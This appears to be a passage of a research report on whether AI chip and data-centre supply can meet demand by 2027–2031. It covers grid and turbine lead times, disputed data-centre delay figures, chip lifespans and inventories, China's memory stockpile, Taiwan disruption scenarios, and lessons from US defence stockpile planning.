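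If the developer needs the campus by the end of 2028, it has two years. A grid connection that takes four years would be ready at the end of 2030, and turbines ordered now would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. Both are too late, so the developer can meet the date only if it has already reserved turbines or can buy someone else's place in the queue.

Colossus 2 in Memphis shows what a fast builder can do in two years. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. Epoch AI's record of the site begins in February 2025, when the site had no computing capacity. By October it had 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects 1,531 megawatts for computing equipment in early 2027. Adding 40% for cooling and other losses gives 2.1 GW after two years. A developer that matched this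 pace would have 2.1 of its 5 GW by the end of 2028, an adequacy ratio of 0.43. The verdict for 2028 would change if the campus were about 2 GW.

If the deadline is the end of 2031, the developer has five years, and the answer depends on where it builds. A four-year grid connection leaves a year to spare, but a seven-year one would not be ready until late 2033. The slowest transmission upgrades would finish between mid-2031 and early 2032 if authorities approved them immediately, so a project that needs one could easily miss the deadline. Turbines ordered now should arrive by the end of 2030.

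| Source of power | Ready by end of 2028? | Ready by end of 2031? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4-year wait | No | Yes, with a year to spare |
| Grid, 7–10-year wait | No | No |
| On-site gas, turbines ordered now | No | Probably |
| On-site gas, turbines already reserved | About 2 GW of 5 | Yes |

The break-even wait for power is two years for the 2028 deadline and five for 2031. Most current waits are between two and five years, so the answer changes from no to yes around 2030 or 2031. Someone who had decided on the same campus in late 2024 would have had four years, just enough for a grid connection in an ordinary area.

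On-site power needs permits and gas pipelines as well as turbines, and these have their own lead times. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a New Mexico campus for OpenAI that Oracle expected to hand over in the first half of 2027. The plan relied on two separate gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter air-quality rules. State officials found that both could exceed it. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but need the same gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, while Epoch AI still lists the campus for completion in 2028.

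Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that only 3% of the sites due in 2026 planned to rely on on-site power alone, although many of the largest campuses combine it with a grid connection.

A buyer that needs 5 GW of computing for 2028, but not all on one campus, can also rent space in some of the 58 GW that US developers are already building. Five gigawatts is about 9% of that total, but other tenants have already signed for much of it, so the answer depends on how much the buyer can win from competitors.

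### Did half of 2026's data centres slip?

In February 2026 Sightline Climate reported that 30–50% of the large data-centre capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open by year-end. It was tracking 777 projects of more than 50 MW each, announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no progress beyond the announcement, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline also cited its finding that developers delayed 26% of the capacity expected in 2025.

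If none of the 11 GW could open in time, 69% of the capacity would be delayed. The 30–50% estimate therefore assumes that 3 to 6 GW of the projects with no visible progress would still open on time. That is hard to reconcile with construction taking at least 12 months, unless Sightline's records missed some building work.

The claim changed as news organisations repeated it. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) correctly described it as worldwide. In April Bloomberg reported that nearly half of the US projects planned for the year would face delay or cancellation, according to Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026). That version used Sightline's US figures of 12 GW due and about a third under construction (Futurism, 2026). Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (2026) then gave the worldwide 16 GW as a US figure.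 Cancellation had become part of the headline, although Sightline had counted only nine cancelled projects. In July the firm Currence published the same range with the same 777 projects (Patrizio, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, 2026), so its outlook adds no new evidence.

SemiAnalysis replied in June that over six months its own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for the data centres that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, build for themselves in North America. Its forecast for colocation, buildings that developers rent to others, had changed by less than 5%. Satellite images showed the two largest hyperscalers alone building more than 5 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues thought that Sightline tracked mainly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed.

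SemiAnalysis also objected to what Sightline counted as planned for 2026. Sightline counted capacity that developers had said would open that year. SemiAnalysis leaves out projects it thinks improbable and puts most early-stage ones in 2028 or later. One example is a 400-megawatt Texas campus whose developer promised a first phase in early 2026 while still looking for partners and customers. Another Texas developer promised 50 megawatts of a 1.2-gigawatt campus for 2026, but some public estimates counted the full 1.2 gigawatts.

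An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose developers announce 16 GW for the year and open 8 GW. A tracker that counted every announcement would show that half the capacity had slipped. A tracker that excluded most of the doubtful projects at the start and forecast 8.5 GW would show a shortfall of about 6% for the same openings.

The evidence on how much capacity is under construction favours SemiAnalysis. Cleanview counted about 5 GW started by US developers in the second quarter of 2025 and 5.4 GW in the third. Most of that would still have been under construction in February 2026, and the two quarters together come to twice Sightline's figure for the whole world. The Register reports that the investment bank Jefferies found 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW due in the United States in 2026. That again leaves half not under construction, but the total is twice the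 one Bloomberg used.

The 1% figure has limits too, because a stable forecast can still be wrong and nobody can check this one until the year is over. SemiAnalysis, like Sightline, sells its forecasts, and it blamed careless AI-written models for the claim without showing how Sightline compiles its data. Established builders also fall behind schedule. GlobeSt reported in January that Meta's Prometheus site would pass 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. In early November the site was not among Epoch AI's three largest, so it had less than 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Even if the 1,360 included cooling, it implied at least 970 megawatts of computing equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues used satellite images to follow a new developer in New Jersey, which had promised its first 50 megawatts in four months and took 10 or 11.

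The right discount for judging whether supply is adequate depends on the starting figure. An analyst who adds up announcements should cut the total for the coming year heavily, perhaps by half. SemiAnalysis's forecast already accounts for delays, so halving it would count them twice.

### Scenarios for 2027 and for the 2030s

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their methods, which mostly extrapolate from measures of how well AI does research and how much research it already automates, gave arrival dates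 for the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. A new chip factory or grid connection started now would not be ready by any of those dates.

Supply for 2027 can still be estimated, because the sites are already visible. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a run on trend in 2027 will take 0.8 to 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run on the whole site gives:

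1.8 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The adequacy ratio is therefore 0.9 to 1.4, but SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic all use the site. A developer with half of its chips would have a ratio of 0.45 to 0.7 and would need a run of about four to seven months to reach 1. A run that long is possible if the model is due at the end of 2027, but not if it is due in February. With so little time left, the developer can change its share of the chips and the length of the run much more easily than it can change the supply.

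Sites already under construction also limit how fast the largest site can grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but Hyperion, the largest in Epoch AI's records for that date, should have 3.7 million. A site not yet started would have to open within about 13 months to close the gap.

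For later dates, the total number of chips depends mostly on factories' future output. The next table starts from 46 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, 26 million of them in 2026, and multiplies output each year by 1.9 or 2.9, the low and high ends of Epoch AI's 2024 range. The figures are in millions.

| End of | Slow growth | Fast growth | Fast ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95 | 121 | 1.3 |
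| 2028 | 189 | 340 | 1.8 |
| 2029 | 368 | 974 | 2.6 |
| 2030 | 706 | 2,813 | 4.0 |

The most demanding version of Epoch AI's 2030 training run, finished in two months by a developer with 10% of the world's chips, requires 480 million chips worldwide. Supply is too low at the end of 2028 at either growth rate. It is enough at the end of 2029 only at the faster rate, and at the end of 2030 at both.

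These figures cover only chips. At Hyperion's planned ratio of chips to power, 706 million H100-equivalents would need about 310 GW for computing equipment, more than the total data-centre capacity the IEA expects worldwide in 2030. More efficient chips would need less power, but 2.8 billion H100-equivalents would still need over 600 GW if efficiency doubled. An analyst looking as far ahead as 2030 therefore has to estimate power and chips together, and can't extrapolate either from a trend.

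Investment can also respond over that period, and it already has. US developers started about 5 GW in the second quarter of 2025 and almost 12 GW a year later. Demand still exceeds what they have finished. Construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, while the share of empty space in the main US markets fell to 1.4%, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). High prices and long queues encourage suppliers to expand, but Nieboer points out that they also inflate requests and reservations. Turbine makers then have to guess how much of the queue is real before they pay for a factory that will take years to open.

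Politics affects the later dates more than the near ones. Nine US states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centres, and those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity, by Cleanview's count. Most of the pledges would affect projects that have not started construction, so they put little of 2027's supply at risk and much more of 2030's. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums because they covered places with almost no data centres, but the November elections have weakened that argument. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. Construction starts fell 28% in the same quarter but recovered in October, the second-busiest month on record, so a lasting slowdown is not yet visible.

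The date of a scenario is uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that, at the pace so far, the rapid takeoff in their scenario would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute to delay it further. Nine months later they expected the crucial step in 2027. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that at under 50% and argued that plans should work whether AI advances that fast or more slowly. A supply study can follow this advice by calculating one ratio for 2027 from chips and sites already on order, and another for 2030 that includes new factories and power stations.

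## What difference do stocks of chips make?

A plan for 2027 has to rely mostly on chips that already exist, and analysts count those chips in different ways. Some chips sold in past years have failed or gone out of use. Others are finished but still need a building, a power connection or an export licence. Companies also hold processors and memory that they have not yet assembled into chips.

### How long chips last

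Epoch AI's sales totals leave out retirements, but its earlier estimate of Nvidia's chips up to early 2025 subtracts them and assumes chips last five years on average. That is roughly midway between two very different results. In Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019, chips averaged about 2.9 years between failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or one per chip every nine years.

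A chip can often go back to work after a failure, so neither figure is a lifespan. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, nonetheless treats Titan's failure rate as a rate of permanent loss and removes 30% of the world's compute every year. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, derives a rate of about 9% a year from Meta's results. Titan's survival records suggest that 30% is too high. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reports that over 95% of chips in the best-cooled part of the machine survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of chips in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest were still working. A continuous loss of 30% a year would have left 41% after three years and 17% after six. Goedecke acknowledges that newer chips, which draw more power, may be less reliable.

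He also traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to a pseudonymous investor's social media post, which quoted an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview.

Operators also need spare chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research system with A100 and H100 chips, and projects that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. A developer that needs 100,000 working chips would then have to own 105,000 to 120,000.

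Owners say they keep chips much longer than three years. ServerNews' *AWS* reports that Amazon's cloud business has never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020, and that Google's seven- and eight-year-old chips are fully used. It adds that both companies have a reason to reassure investors. *Nvidia* (2026), an article on iXBT, reports that the company's chief executive claims a chip life of eight years or more, and he has a similar interest. A signed contract is better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that a customer has rented A100s from the cloud company CoreWeave into 2029.

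Part of the reason is that older data centres can't support newer systems. An eight-chip A100 system draws 6.5 kilowatts and fits in an older hall designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's current racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling.

In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) noted that the price of renting an H100 had fallen 70% from its peak of over $8 an hour, and argued that demand for older chips was weak. But the price then rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to close to $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026).

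Service life therefore depends partly on how scarce chips and power are. Owners keep old chips running when chips are scarce, but have a reason to replace them when power is scarce, since by Goedecke's figures a newer chip may draw twice the power of an A100 and do five times the work. A scenario with both a severe chip shortage and rapid retirement is probably inconsistent.

The period over which a company depreciates a chip is a poor substitute for the time the chip stays in service. The investor Michael Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they spread the cost of chips over too many years. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs. Such a chip should be counted as in service, whatever its book value.

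The assumed chip lifetime changes the total stock much less when sales are growing fast. If sales grow by a factor g each year and every chip lasts L years, the share of all chips ever sold that is still in service is 1 − g^(−L). If owners instead lose chips at a constant yearly rate δ, the share is ln g ÷ (ln g + δ).

| Assumption | Sales grow 2.5× a year | 1.7× | 1.25× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips last 8 years | 100% | 99% | 83% |
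| Chips last 5 years | 99% | 93% | 67% |
| Chips last 3 years | 94% | 80% | 49% |
| 9% lost each year | 91% | 85% | 71% |
| 30% lost each year | 75% | 64% | 43% |

The first column is close to the growth seen since 2024. The second is roughly the growth in computing power that Dean expected after 2027.

Assuming that chips last only three years makes almost no difference at present. It would remove only the 1.6 million or so sold before 2024 from the 46 million H100-equivalents that buyers will have received by the end of 2026. On the slow-growth path from Epoch AI's 2024 range, it would cut the total at the end of 2030 from 706 million to about 610 million, which is still more than the 480 million that the most demanding version of Epoch AI's training run requires.

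### Sold, delivered and running

Epoch AI's early-2025 estimate of total computing fell from about 4 million H100s' worth to 3 million when the assumed average chip life was cut from nine years to three. Varying the assumed delay between sale and operation from one month to six gave totals between 3 and 5 million. The estimate is therefore at least as sensitive to the delay as to chip life.

If chips take d years to go into service and the total number sold grows by a factor of g each year, the number sold is g^d times the number running. At growth of 2.6 times a year, counting every chip sold as running overstates the number running by 27% if the delay is three months and by 61% if it is six. If growth slowed to 1.25 times a year, the errors would shrink to 6% and 12%.

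Epoch AI's sales data count most chips when buyers receive them. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, however, Epoch AI relies on a company statement of February 2026 that implies 1.4 million chips, which it treats as closer to a count of chips deployed. Before that statement, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million from satellite images and assumptions about which customers used the chips, and it placed only about 1 million in the two large data centres it could see. The earlier estimate was about 1.8 times the later figure, which shows how uncertain these counts are, even for one of the largest chip designers.

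Companies can also shorten the delay between delivery and operation. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft cut this delay by about 20% in one quarter in its largest regions. If that shortened the delay from 3 months to 2.4, there would be a one-time increase of about 5% in the number of chips running.

It's harder to tell how many finished chips are idle because they lack a building or power. In the same quarter Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital equipment instead of the $50.7 billion it had forecast, because some partners had not provided data-centre capacity on time. In August 2026 CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 GW of power but only 1.5 GW online. By contrast, Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that cloud companies had told him they planned their power years ago and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.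 Although these reports concern different companies and dates, they suggest that late buildings hold up some chips but that ordinary installation time accounts for most of the gap.

A chip count based on electricity use includes only chips that are running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses this method for OpenAI, starting from the gigawatts of power the company has disclosed.

### Chips made but not sold

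Sales figures leave out chips that factories have finished but designers have not yet sold. Epoch AI had to add these unsold chips to estimate what share of the world's wafers, packaging and memory is used for AI chips.

Epoch AI first dates production earlier than sales, assigning about 77% of the wafers and two-thirds of the packaging and memory for chips sold in a given quarter to the quarter before. It then adds inventory. For Nvidia, it assumes that 70–80% of the inventory's value relates to AI chips, divides that value by the cost of making one chip, and assumes that about 70% of half-finished chips have already reached packaging. It leaves out AMD's half-finished chips to avoid counting them twice, because most were sold in the following quarter. Google's and Amazon's accounts don't include stocks held by their outside partners, so the estimates for these two companies are probably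 too low.

Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that components for Nvidia's chips cost $13.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, three-quarters of the inventory (about $16 billion) equals about 3.6 months of production. The finished chips alone equal about 1.5 months, or less than one month without the H200s that Nvidia was holding for China.

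Export controls have stranded three batches of chips:

- H20. The United States restricted this chip for the Chinese market in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Epoch AI converts that to 600,000–700,000 chips, which matches independent reports.
- MI308X. AMD wrote off $800 million of this chip in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of it when it received licences and sold some.
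- H200. Of the 700,000 that Nvidia held at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that factories finished 45% in the third quarter. It deducts $2.45 billion for the whole batch from Nvidia's finished goods so that these chips don't also count as newer ones.

Sellers sometimes find other buyers for stranded chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s outside China in one quarter. At Epoch AI's estimated price of about $11,400 per chip, that is roughly 57,000 chips, or 9% of the batch.

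An H200 finished in August 2025 appears in the component data for mid-2025, in the sales data only once a buyer takes delivery, and in the installed base some months after that. Adding figures from all three sources may count the chip three times, and using only sales data misses it until delivery.

### Months of cover

Months of cover measures how long a stock can fill the gap between the chips a buyer needs and the chips it can get, much as military planners work out how long munitions will last. Suppose that a buyer's need for new chips grows 2.5 times a year, that today's output exactly meets it, and that the buyer holds three months of today's output. The stock runs out after T months, where

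(12 ÷ ln g) × (g^(T/12) − 1) − f × T = m

Here g is the yearly growth in need, m is the stock in months of today's output, and f is the fraction of today's output that continues. If output stops, f is 0 and the equation gives T directly:

T = (12 ÷ ln g) × ln(1 + m × ln g ÷ 12) = 13.1 × ln(1.229) ≈ 2.7 months

If output continues but stops growing, f is 1 and T is about 8 months. If needs also stop growing, there is no gap and the buyer does not draw on the stock.

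| Stock, in months of today's output | Output stops | Output halves | Output stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 14.5 |

A small stock of chips lasts a long time if output stops growing but doesn't fall, for instance because a new packaging plant opens late. One month of output covers the gap between needs and output for nearly five months, because the gap starts at zero. If needs grew only 1.25 times a year, three months of output would last 17 months.

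Because of the same growth, a stock of chips covers less time the longer it is held. Three months of today's output would meet only 1.2 months of need next year and about half a month in two years. Stored chips also lose value as newer ones appear. If they keep a fraction v of their value each year and need grows by a factor of g, a stock of m months covers m × (v ÷ g)^t months after t years. Epoch AI assumed in early 2025 that chip prices fall 30% a year, in line with A100s and H100s selling for about half their original price after two years. At that rate (v = 0.7), three months of cover falls to 0.8 months after one year and 0.2 after two.

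The right value of v depends on what the chips are used for. An H200 will do as many operations per second next year as it does this year, so by that measure it loses no value. For running AI agents, one GB300 does the work of about eight H200s, so the 700,000 stored H200s can do the work of fewer than 90,000 GB300s.

Keeping a constant three months' stock of chips would also be expensive. While need grows 2.5 times a year, the buyer has to put aside about 23% of current output to keep the stock in proportion. At $3 an hour, storing an H100 for a year means losing about $26,000 in rent before power and hosting costs, slightly more than the $25,000 average price that Nvidia's totals imply for that generation. A company with room to run its chips therefore has little reason to store them. Stratechery makes a related point about Taiwan, that companies are reluctant to pay for insurance against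 political risks that may never materialise.

### China's stored parts

Chinese companies had a better reason to stockpile because they knew export controls were coming. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, used processors from TSMC and imported HBM in its Ascend chips until the United States tightened its rules. The controls on memory took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of that year, $2.65 billion of HBM, 36% of world supply, went somewhere other than the four large American chip designers. In the next quarter, the figure fell to $940 million, or 15%.

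SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks of memory to Chinese companies in December 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, and the newer 910C, which joins two such processors, uses eight. The table below shows how long the 7 million stacks would last under different estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, if Huawei had all of them and no other supply.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents | Stacks used in a year | Months the store lasts |
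|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000–160,000 | 0.8–1.6 million | 53–105 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 | 4.2 million | 20 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 | 5.8 million | 14 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 | 5.6 million | 15 |

Other Chinese firms surely took some of the memory, and Huawei may have bought more in earlier months, so the last column is only a guide.

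Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 is four times the Commerce Department's. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, both estimates can be right, and about 600,000 of the chips depended on imported parts. The 800,000 chips contain 1.4 million processors, of which Chinese factories would have made 200,000 to 400,000. Huawei would have taken the other million or more from its stock that year. Nobody can extend the 2025 figure to later years without knowing how many stored processors are left.

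No official count has settled which estimate was right. Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's figure for the 910C because it was more detailed. Bloomberg had reported about 300,000 910Cs for 2025 and plans to double that in 2026. Doubling would only bring Huawei to the level Epoch AI believes it had already reached.

The stockpile of memory also makes it doubtful that Huawei's output kept rising. At Epoch AI's rate of use, 7 million stacks would run out around the spring of 2026. A later Epoch AI analysis puts Nvidia's supply of usable HBM at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories make more. At $15 a gigabyte, Nvidia bought about 1.6 billion gigabytes in 2025. If its supply doubled in 2026, the 73-fold gap would leave Huawei enough for about 350,000 910Cs, well below its 2025 output of 600,000. Projecting that output forward without asking where the parts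 came from would miss the fall.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is easier to track because it publishes production figures. It made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. Its main AI chip accounted for about 110,000 of the sales, or roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, too few to change the total.

Imports of finished chips could matter more than either company's output. The H200s Nvidia held at the end of 2025 amount to about ten days of world sales at the early-2026 rate, but they exceed everything Huawei made in 2025. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. That would be about 3.3 million of the 33 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide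 by mid-2026, so importing three million H200s would nearly double China's total.

CFR also argues that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. That comparison shows who is ahead, but it is little help in judging whether China has enough chips for a particular purpose. A training run on trend for 2027 needs 0.6 to 1 million H100-equivalents for six months at 40% utilisation. Huawei's combined output for 2024 and 2025, about 710,000 H100-equivalents, gives an adequacy ratio of 0.7 to 1.1 if every chip works on that run. China's estimated total of 3.3 million gives 3.4 to 5.3, but if one developer has 20% of those chips, its ratio is again 0.7 to 1.1. Much of China's total comes from stored parts and imported chips, so a scenario for 2030 can't assume that supply will keep growing as it has.

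### If Taiwan's output stopped

For most other buyers, the largest threat to supply is an interruption in Taiwan, because nearly all leading AI chips depend on TSMC's plants there. Memory comes mostly from South Korean firms, but it would accumulate unused without packaging lines to attach it to the chips.

TSMC's Arizona plants would not fill the gap, because their chips go to Taiwan for packaging until TSMC opens its planned packaging lines in Arizona. If Taiwan's lines stopped, the Arizona wafers would need another packager. Amkor, whose main plants are outside Taiwan, expects to handle 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. At ten AI chips per wafer, that is 200,000 chips a month, about 9% of the output that DIGITIMES forecasts for the year. Some of that capacity is already meant for server processors, and moving a chip design to a new packager takes time.

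A disruption in Taiwan would take a while to affect data centres. Packaging a chip's parts takes up to about eight weeks, so sales could continue for two months if half-finished chips could leave the island. Chips already sold would keep coming online for another three to six months. If nothing could leave, buyers outside China would have less than a month's supply of finished chips from Nvidia's stock, plus any chips they had yet to install.

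Stratechery describes Chinese missiles destroying TSMC's plants without an invasion, but doesn't specify how long the disruption would last or how many chips would be in stock. A new TSMC plant takes three to five years to reach full output, so the gap in supply would last about that long. A blockade that left the plants intact might last months.

The table below covers total interruptions to chip output of several lengths, each beginning in January 2027. It starts from the 46 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 and assumes that output is otherwise even through the year and recovers immediately. The last column shows the stock that would fill the gap if need grew 2.5-fold a year.

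| Length | Sold by end of 2027, slow growth | Fast growth | Stock needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 million | 121 million | none |
| 3 months | 83 million | 102 million | 7 million |
| 6 months | 71 million | 84 million | 16 million |
| 12 months | 46 million | 46 million | 43 million |
| 36 months | 46 million | 46 million | 415 million |

A stock of 7 million chips is slightly more than three months of 2026 output, so a determined buyer or government could hold enough to get through a short blockade. To cover a year, it would have to store nearly as many chips as the world has ever bought, and no stockpile could cover three years of continued growth.

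A scenario that needs only existing chips is much less exposed to an interruption in supply. A training run on Colossus 2 in early 2027 would go ahead on machines already installed. Keeping today's services running would require only replacements for failed chips. If 9% of the 46 million H100-equivalents in place are lost each year, that is about 4 million chips a year. Three months of stored output would cover those losses for about a year and a half, or for less than six months at the 30% loss rate in *GATE*.

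## What have defence studies found when planning assumptions changed?

Military planners were estimating how long stocks would last, and how quickly factories could replace them, decades before anyone did so for AI chips. To judge whether a country's defence industrial base (the firms and state plants that make its weapons and military supplies) could support a war, they first have to assume a particular war, and the answer depends heavily on which one they choose.

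### How a defence study works

The planner chooses an opponent, a length for the war and the amount of warning beforehand, then uses simulations or records of past wars to estimate how much of each weapon the forces would use per day. Stocks cover the first part of that use and factories have to supply the rest. The planner compares the amount needed from factories with two production rates listed in the Pentagon's budget documents. The normal rate is what a plant makes with one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The surge rate is the most it could make with extra shifts and its existing tools.

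For a single weapon, this gives the same kind of ratio as for chips:

adequacy ratio = (stock + output during the war) ÷ (use per day × days of war)

The figures for this example come from *Arsenal of Procrastination* by Ruhe and Cicurel (2026) of JINSA, a Washington think tank that wants larger US arsenals. They estimated that the United States had about 1,100 PAC-3 Patriots, missiles that shoot down other missiles and aircraft, in July 2026. They assumed that a war with China would use 2,400 in 39 days, or about 62 a day. Factories can make 650 a year at the normal rate and 2,000 at the surge rate. In the table, only the length of the war changes, and production is assumed to run at the stated rate from the first day.

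| Length of war | Patriots needed | Ratio, stock only | With normal output | With surge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 860 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| 39 days | 2,400 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 1 year | 22,500 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Surge output raises the break-even length only from about 18 days to about 20. Warning time makes a bigger difference. If factories ran at the surge rate for a year before a 39-day war, the ratio would rise from 0.55 to 1.4.

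### Planning for short wars

The Pentagon has several times changed its assumptions about how long a war would last. *Ammunition Industrial Base* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, covers the changes up to the mid-1990s.

| Period | Planning rule for ammunition |
|---|---|
| Before July 1976 | Stocks last until production catches up with use |
| From July 1976 | Stocks last six months, then industry takes over |
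| 1978 | Industry may be large enough for total mobilisation |
| 1979 | New plants sized for a 180-day requirement |
| 1980 | New plants sized for a 90-day requirement |
| Mid-1990s | Stocks cover two nearly simultaneous regional wars of 60–120 days, and industry refills them afterwards |

Under the last rule, planners assumed that each war would end before extra production could help. Surge capacity therefore no longer mattered, and planners judged the industry's health mainly by how long it would take to refill the stocks.

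The amount of ammunition that the services had to hold for war fell by more than 70% between 1992 and 1994. The industry also shrank, from 286 active plants owned and run by private firms in 1978 to 52 in 1995. The Army expected production capacity for artillery shells to fall from 953,000 a month in 1992 to 151,000 in 2001.

The Pentagon judged this smaller industry adequate, and GAO agreed, provided that the official assumptions were right. GAO examined 152 of the 752 kinds of ammunition that were in short supply and found no shortage caused by a lack of production capacity. But it also showed how easily the conclusion could change. In 1994 the Army's annual analysis was pessimistic about industry's ability to refill the stocks. A year later the analysis was much more favourable, partly because of extra funding but largely because the Army had changed how much it wanted to refill and how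 quickly.

An invented example shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose industry can replace 20% of a stockpile each year. If the Army wants to replace the whole stockpile in three years, it needs 33% a year, so industry falls short and the ratio of capacity to need is 0.6. If the Army accepts three-quarters of the stockpile in five years, it needs 15% a year and the ratio is 1.3.

Most private studies of the time found the ammunition industry inadequate. One, for a coalition of ammunition firms, assumed each regional war would last 180 days, while the Pentagon assumed 60 to 120. At the same daily use, the longer war requires 1.5 to 3 times as much ammunition. The firms stood to gain from larger orders, but the Pentagon's evidence had weaknesses too. In 1994 the Pentagon got enough financial data to assess only 57 of 102 firms, and it assumed the other 45 were sound. It also counted older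 ammunition as an adequate substitute when the best kinds ran out.

The assumed length of a war also affects the goals for the National Defense Stockpile, a US government store of raw materials that weapons makers might be unable to import in wartime. If industry needs 100 tonnes of a metal a year and can count on 70 tonnes a year from safe suppliers, the stockpile must hold 90 tonnes for a three-year emergency but only 30 for a one-year emergency. Planning for the shorter emergency cuts the goal by two-thirds, even though annual supply and demand are the same.

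### How long would it take to replace everything?

By the late 2010s the Pentagon was again planning for a long war against a great power. Cancian (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, tested whether industry was ready for one. Cancian, a former Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presented the paper to a symposium of the Naval Postgraduate School. He calculated how many years it would take to replace the whole inventory of each weapon:

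years = lead time + (inventory − lead time × normal rate) ÷ surge rate

The plant still works at its normal rate during the lead time, so the formula subtracts that period's output from the inventory to be replaced. The Apache attack helicopter has an inventory of 639, a normal rate of 98 a year, a surge rate of 144 a year and a lead time of one year. Replacement takes 1 + (639 − 98) ÷ 144, or about 4.8 years, compared with 6.5 years at the normal rate.

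| Weapons | Rate | Mean years | Median years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major programmes, 2020 | normal | 14.4 | 10.3 |
| Major programmes, 2020 | surge | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Major programmes, 1999 | surge | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Missiles and munitions, 2020 | surge | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Smaller programmes, 2020 | surge | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Surging production cut the average replacement time by only 40%. Moving from one shift a day to three should in theory triple output, but plants and tools limit how much more most programmes can make. Replacement times for warships, which Cancian calculated separately, were far longer, at 11 years for supply ships and 54 for aircraft carriers.

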